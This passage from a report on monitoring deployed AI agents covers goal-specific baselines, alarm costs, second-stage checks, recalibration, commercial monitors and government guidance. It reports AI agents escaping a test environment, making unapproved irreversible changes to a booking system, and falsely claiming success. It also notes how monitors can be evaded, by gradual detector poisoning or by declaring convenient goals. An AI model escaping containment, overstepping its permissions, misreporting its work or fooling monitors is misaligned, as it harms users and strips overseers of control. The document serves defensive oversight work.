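*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring framework that keeps a separate baseline for each goal. Each baseline records how often the agent uses each tool, how often other events occur and in what order. MI9 compares recent behaviour with the baseline using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. For measurements such as response time, it tests statistically whether recent values tend to be higher or lower than earlier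 ones.

When an agent declares a new goal, MI9 adopts a new baseline only if the agent's behaviour and outside information support the change. Otherwise an agent could excuse any action by announcing a suitable goal. MI9 also treats a departure from the baseline as a risk factor rather than a violation. For example, a trading agent that changes its position sizes without changing its goal may get closer monitoring and lower limits until a person reviews it.

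Keeping a separate baseline for each goal requires more data. If an operator has 1,000 sound runs spread evenly over 20 goals, each baseline has only 50 runs, too few for either calibration method to guarantee a false-alarm rate of 1%. For a new goal, MI9 uses the baseline of a similar goal if it can. Otherwise, it starts with cautious thresholds or uses general anomaly detection, and it adjusts the thresholds as data accumulate.

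The evidence for MI9 is weak. Wang and colleagues tested it on 1,033 synthetic scenarios and report that it detected 99.8% of violations. Language models wrote the traces and judged the results. The "false positive rate" is the share of detections that were wrong, so it doesn't show how many correct runs MI9 would flag. The main results cover the whole framework, including its written rules, so they don't measure how much the separate baselines contributed.

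### Weighting alarms by severity

Whether low precision is acceptable depends on how much a missed deviation costs. Suppose checking an alarm takes $5 worth of a person's time, and each bad run caught saves $100. In the example with 100 bad runs among 10,000, checking all 566 alarms costs $2,830 and saves $7,100, although only 13% of the alarms are correct. With ten bad runs instead of 100, the checks cost about $2,500 and save only $710.

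An operator can set a low alarm threshold for payments and deletions and a high one for lookups. People then have fewer alarms to read, but small deviations go unreported, including some that lead to larger ones. For example, an agent that skips a lookup may later refund the wrong order.

MI9 scores each agent from 0 to 1 on its autonomy, ability to adapt and memory between sessions, and responds more strongly to the same violation when the agent's score is higher. A simple support agent scores about 0.03, and a financial analyst agent that sets its own subgoals scores about 0.8. The score is a crude measure of possible harm, since a simple agent with access to payments can still lose a lot of money.

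Another option is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, an operations research paper, argues that acting on every signal is too costly when attackers are rare, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies for how long to wait before responding. Waiting is reasonable while an agent is only reading data, but not when its next call is an irreversible payment.

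### A second check before a person is disturbed

A second monitor can examine only the runs that the first one flags. Suppose that Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the 55% recall and 5% false-alarm rate that Dubey measured, reviews the alarms from the base-rate example. If its errors were independent of the first monitor's, the results for 10,000 runs with 100 bad ones would change as follows:

| | True alarms | False alarms | Missed bad runs | Precision |
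|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 71 | 495 | 29 | 13% |
| With the second check | 39 | 26 | 61 | 60% |

People would have to look at 65 alarms instead of 566, but the number of missed bad runs would double.

The monitors' errors won't be fully independent, because an unusual but sound run may well trigger both, so more false alarms would remain than if they were. The second check can also reject correct alarms about faults that it is bad at recognising. Dubey's judge, for instance, would have rejected most of the statistical monitor's correct alarms about corrupted tool results. An operator could choose a check to suit each type of alarm, for example by using a program to recalculate a total and the judge to assess a change of goal.

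Kumar and colleagues tested a second stage that could also repair the run. When CURA raised an alarm at the 20% limit, Claude Opus 5 read the task, the plan, the recent steps and the current screen. It could give the agent a short correction or make it plan again, at most twice per task. The agent reran 70 tasks it had failed before. The alarm went off in 38 of these reruns, and the agent solved 23 of the 70 tasks. It also solved 23, though not the same ones, when Claude Opus 5 was the planner for all the failed tasks. Some of these successes are probably due to luck, since every task got a second attempt.

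The false alarms also did some harm. CURA had flagged 46 of the originally successful runs, and when Kumar and colleagues repeated those tasks with the same supervision, the agent failed eight of them. Claude Opus 5 hadn't intervened in two of the eight, so the supervision didn't cause every failure. Overall, the number of solved tasks rose from 290 to 305. Stopping the agent at each alarm instead, with a threshold that flagged 10% of successful runs, would have reduced the share of solved tasks from 80% to 72%.

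### Recalibrating after each change

After a change of model, tools or settings, the operator needs new healthy runs before trusting the old threshold. Kumar and colleagues recommend recalibrating CURA for each new setup, which requires only successful runs. Dubey's monitor needs at least 15 healthy runs to learn what is normal, but split-conformal calibration needs 19 to guarantee a false-alarm rate of 5%. The operator can collect these runs before release by having the new model repeat a fixed set of test tasks, but this works only if those tasks resemble the real ones.

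A retrained monitor may not work as well as before. Kumar and colleagues also fitted their method to UI-TARS, a much weaker agent with 7 billion parameters. Adding measurements of behaviour and screens to run length and token count raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.83 for the stronger agent, but lowered it from 0.78 to 0.77 for UI-TARS. One possible reason is that the monitor had only 113 successful UI-TARS runs to learn from. The agents also fail in different ways, as UI-TARS tends to repeat itself until it runs out of steps, while the stronger agent usually stops and claims success. Sound runs are enough to reset the false-alarm rate, but the operator needs some faulty runs to check whether the monitor still detects faults.

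Recalibration can also hide a real problem. Suppose a new model skips the policy check in 30% of its refunds but usually pays the right amount anyway. The old monitor raises many alarms, and the operator attributes them to the change of model. Retraining the monitor on the new model's successful runs then stops the alarms. Axelsson mentions a deliberate version, in which an attacker gradually trains a detector to treat the attack as normal. Operators can guard against both by keeping the written rules fixed during retraining and having a person review any sequence of steps that is common in the new runs but was rare in the old ones.

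## What do deployed monitors check, and what follows a flag?

Like research systems, deployed monitors check the order and number of an agent's tool calls, missing steps, loops, and how many tokens and how much computing time the agent uses. As of late 2026, some products only alert staff after the run, while others correct or stop the agent during it. The makers of the three products described below explain how the products work but give no recall or false-alarm rates, so buyers can't compare them with monitors researchers have tested. The best response to a flag depends largely on whether anyone can undo the action.

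### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

Google's service analyses the logs and traces that an agent produces. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers:

1. Statistical and small machine-learning models scan the traffic and pick out unusual sessions.
2. A language model examines those sessions, decides whether each one is a threat and explains its verdict.
3. A closer analysis looks at individual tool calls and their parameters.

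The service does all this separately from the running agent, in what Google calls near real time, so it doesn't slow the agent down but also can't hold back a payment. Release notes from Google Cloud (2026) mention another tool on the same platform, a policy engine that gives requests an allow or deny verdict.

Google's service looks for five kinds of problem. Four come from a list of agent risks by OWASP, a software security organisation: misuse of tools, abuse of identities or privileges, failures that spread or loop, and "rogue" agents that abandon their role or instructions. The fifth is excessive use of computing power, tokens or bandwidth. Each finding goes to Google's security console with a severity level, a plain-language explanation and recommended actions, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*. In September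 2026 the service was in private preview. It covers only agents built with Google's development kit and running on its platform.

In one example, a user asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time, and the agent keeps calling the same tool until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. This causes no error and may not break any explicit policy. A check for identical calls would miss it, because each call starts at a different place in the list. The first layer can flag the unusual pattern, but the language model then has to decide whether the user had a good reason for the request.

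A refund without a policy check (V L R C) could count as rogue behaviour if the agent's instructions require the check. But the language model examines only sessions that the first layer has flagged. If agents skip the check often enough for this to look normal to the first layer, those sessions may never reach the model.

Google is working on a way for customers to define their own anomalies, using natural language and fixed rules, and to test these definitions on past traffic. Such a test would show how often a definition raises an alarm, but the customer would still have to examine some flagged runs to estimate how many alarms are false.

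### Stated and learned sequences

Monte Carlo, a company that sells monitoring for data and AI systems, lets operators state the expected sequence themselves. Sekuj (2026), in *Agent Trajectory Monitors*, describes conditions on the order of steps, on how often a step occurs and on whether two steps occur together. For the refund agent, an operator could use them as follows:

| Type of condition | Alert if | Run it would flag |
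|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence | A refund occurs without a policy check | V L R C |
| Order | A policy check does not occur before a refund | V L R P C |
| Frequency | A refund occurs more than once | V L P R R C |

The conditions that Sekuj lists closely resemble the DECLARE templates. An operator should test how the order condition treats a run with no refund, because *AgentLTL*'s ready-made test would flag an agent that rightly declined one. The listed conditions also concern only which steps occur, so they wouldn't catch a $900 refund on a $40 order.

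A Sekuj alert gives the number of traces that broke its condition, a list of them and a graph of earlier breaches. The graph could help an operator notice that agents began to skip a step after someone changed the prompt. Sekuj doesn't describe any way to block a call.

Optimizely, which sells marketing software, has built a monitor that learns the usual sequence for each agent. Its product lead, Bokil (2026), describes four modes in *Beyond evals*:

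- **Learn.** The monitor collects data from successful runs.
- **Observe.** It flags and logs anomalies but doesn't intervene.
- **Enforce.** It stops runs that deviate too far from the learned patterns.
- **Rescue.** It pauses the run and writes a correction, for example telling an agent that has searched three times to stop searching and write the email template.

The monitor combines the number of calls, the choice of tools, the duration of the run and the order of steps into one anomaly score. If correction fails, the run ends when it reaches a fixed limit. Bokil gives no figures for how often the corrections work.

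The observe mode is a sensible precaution because an operator can count false alarms before the monitor can stop anything. But learning a separate baseline for each agent is slow if the agent seldom runs. One of Bokil's example agents updates web pages once a month. If each update is one run, it would take 19 months to collect the 19 sound runs that split-conformal calibration needs for a 5% limit on false alarms. The monitor also learns from successful runs, so it can learn to treat any shortcuts in them as normal.

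*Seeing the Invisible*, the security vendor Exabeam's description of its product, lists simpler alerts for an agent's first use of a tool and for high-risk use after hours from a new location. First use is easy to detect, but the alert will also go off whenever an operator gives an agent a new tool.

### The November 2026 survey

Many security teams want to monitor agents' behaviour but don't have a clear picture of what is normal. Abnormal AI, a security company, surveyed security professionals for a report published in November 2026. 43% said AI agents would be their organisation's largest investment in behavioural monitoring over the next two years, more than three times the share for the next most common answer (Pogorelec, 2026, *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*). Yet 46% said they could not establish safe baselines for agents (Geller, 2026, *Companies struggle to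 know what normal looks like for AI agents*).

By contrast, about two in five respondents rated their organisations very or extremely effective at establishing and maintaining such baselines. These are self-assessments, and respondents may have understood "baseline" differently. A list of the tools an agent usually calls is much easier to produce than a baseline that can reveal a skipped check. Only about half said their organisations kept baselines for AI agents, compared with 76% for user sign-ins.

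The sponsor, Abnormal AI, has an interest in the result because it benefits if customers believe they lack baselines. Its *News & Press* page advertises a product that detects risky behaviour by agents in cloud systems.

Some security teams can't tell which agent took an action, so they can't assemble a trace to compare with any model of expected behaviour. One software company's security chief gave the example of AI activity that lasts 30 seconds on a virtual machine. The team may see the network traffic but not know which agent caused it, particularly if another process created that agent for a single job.

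### Official guidance

The Australian government has added agents to its technical standard for AI in public agencies. Under the Australian Government's *Agentic AI addendum*, agencies must continuously monitor individual agents and the systems they belong to. The Australian Government lists what this may include, such as:

- the sequence of an agent's actions
- unexpected patterns of behaviour
- whether the agent follows its rules and stays within its permissions
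- drift away from its goals
- high token use and delays

Monitoring is mandatory, but the listed items are only examples, so an agency could comply without checking the order of steps. Agencies should also set up a "control tower", a central place where staff can oversee all their agents. For emergencies, the addendum recommends kill switches and a way to restore the last known safe state.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, May 2026) is joint advice for governments and companies from six cyber-security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends anomaly detection that uses rules or behavioural baselines and triggers alerts or pauses. It also recommends that monitors flag differences between what an agent says it intends and what it does.

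Much of their advice is about how to respond to a flag. Agents should stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default, and unexpected behaviour should automatically reduce an agent's permissions. Operators should classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and require human approval before any high-impact action. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary.

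The agencies set no acceptable error rate for a monitor. They recommend several independent monitoring systems that check each other, but don't say whether organisations should act on one alarm or only when the monitors agree. The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which may rule out paying refunds.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated some of this advice in July, after OpenAI models left their test environment and accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers. It called for live monitoring, alerts for unusual behaviour, a way to stop agents, and actions that people can review and, if necessary, reverse.

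### Choosing a response

The following month, an AI assistant made unapproved changes in an Australian gym-booking system to reserve classes for its user. It removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse this, according to an ABC News report cited by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026). An alert after the removal could have brought in staff to repair the damage, but only a check beforehand could have prevented it.

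The main responses differ in the actions they suit, in the delay they cause and in their effect on the task:

| Response | Most suitable for | Delay | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the deviation | Harmless actions | None | None |
| Warn staff | Actions that staff can reverse | None for the agent, but possibly hours before staff act | None until staff act |
| Ask the agent to reconsider | Actions it hasn't executed yet | One or more model calls | The agent can usually continue |
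| Block the call | Irreversible actions | A check before each call | The agent must find another way |
| Roll back and retry | Actions that software can undo | Part of the run again | May rescue a failing run |
| Stop the run | Severe or spreading harm | None | The task stays unfinished |
| Ask a person | Irreversible actions with high stakes | Minutes to hours | The agent continues if the person approves |

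Logs and warnings don't interfere with correct runs, but staff may react slowly. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey of 600 security chiefs by the vendor Trellix, in which detection and response took 15 hours on average. An agent that issued a faulty refund every ten minutes would issue 90 in that time. There can also be too many warnings to read. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that 94.1% of AI-related security alerts were noise, although this figure isn't specific to monitors that check agents' behaviour.

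In experiments, correcting an agent has mostly worked better than stopping it. In ProbGuard's household test, agents completed far more tasks with warnings than with halting at the same threshold. In *AgentLTL*, block-and-warn led to more correct answers than soft-block for most models.

An agent may not change its behaviour after a message from the monitor, so if its next action is irreversible, the monitor should hold the call until the agent proposes one that passes the check. A correction can also make a good run worse. If Optimizely's monitor told an agent to stop searching when it needed a fourth search, the agent would have to write its email with too little information.

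If software can undo the agent's actions, rolling them back can rescue a failing run, especially if the monitor also reports which check failed, as in Dubey's experiment. The joint guidance also recommends that the operator roll back the agent itself to an earlier version that behaved well. This can stop a fault introduced by a new prompt or model, but it doesn't undo what the agent has already done.

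Human sign-off is the slowest way to approve a call, and many organisations don't require it. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, and only 49% can audit every action. Requiring sign-off on every call would remove much of the benefit of using an agent, so a monitor can select the calls that need it.

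How precise the monitor must be depends on how much harm a mistaken response does. In the earlier example with 100 bad runs among 10,000, the monitor raised about seven false alarms for each true one. Holding every flagged action is then worthwhile only if the average loss prevented by holding a bad action is more than seven times the harm done by delaying a sound one. A wrong refund of $900 probably meets that test if the delay is a few minutes, but an unnecessary order lookup doesn't. Stopping the run does more harm than a short delay because the task stays unfinished, so it is justified only if the possible loss is larger or the monitor is more precise.

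The refund agent's operator could therefore log an extra lookup and remind the agent of a missing confirmation before the session closes. If the agent proposed a refund without a policy check, the monitor would hold the payment and prompt the agent to do the check first. The monitor would involve a person only if the agent proposed the same refund again without checking.
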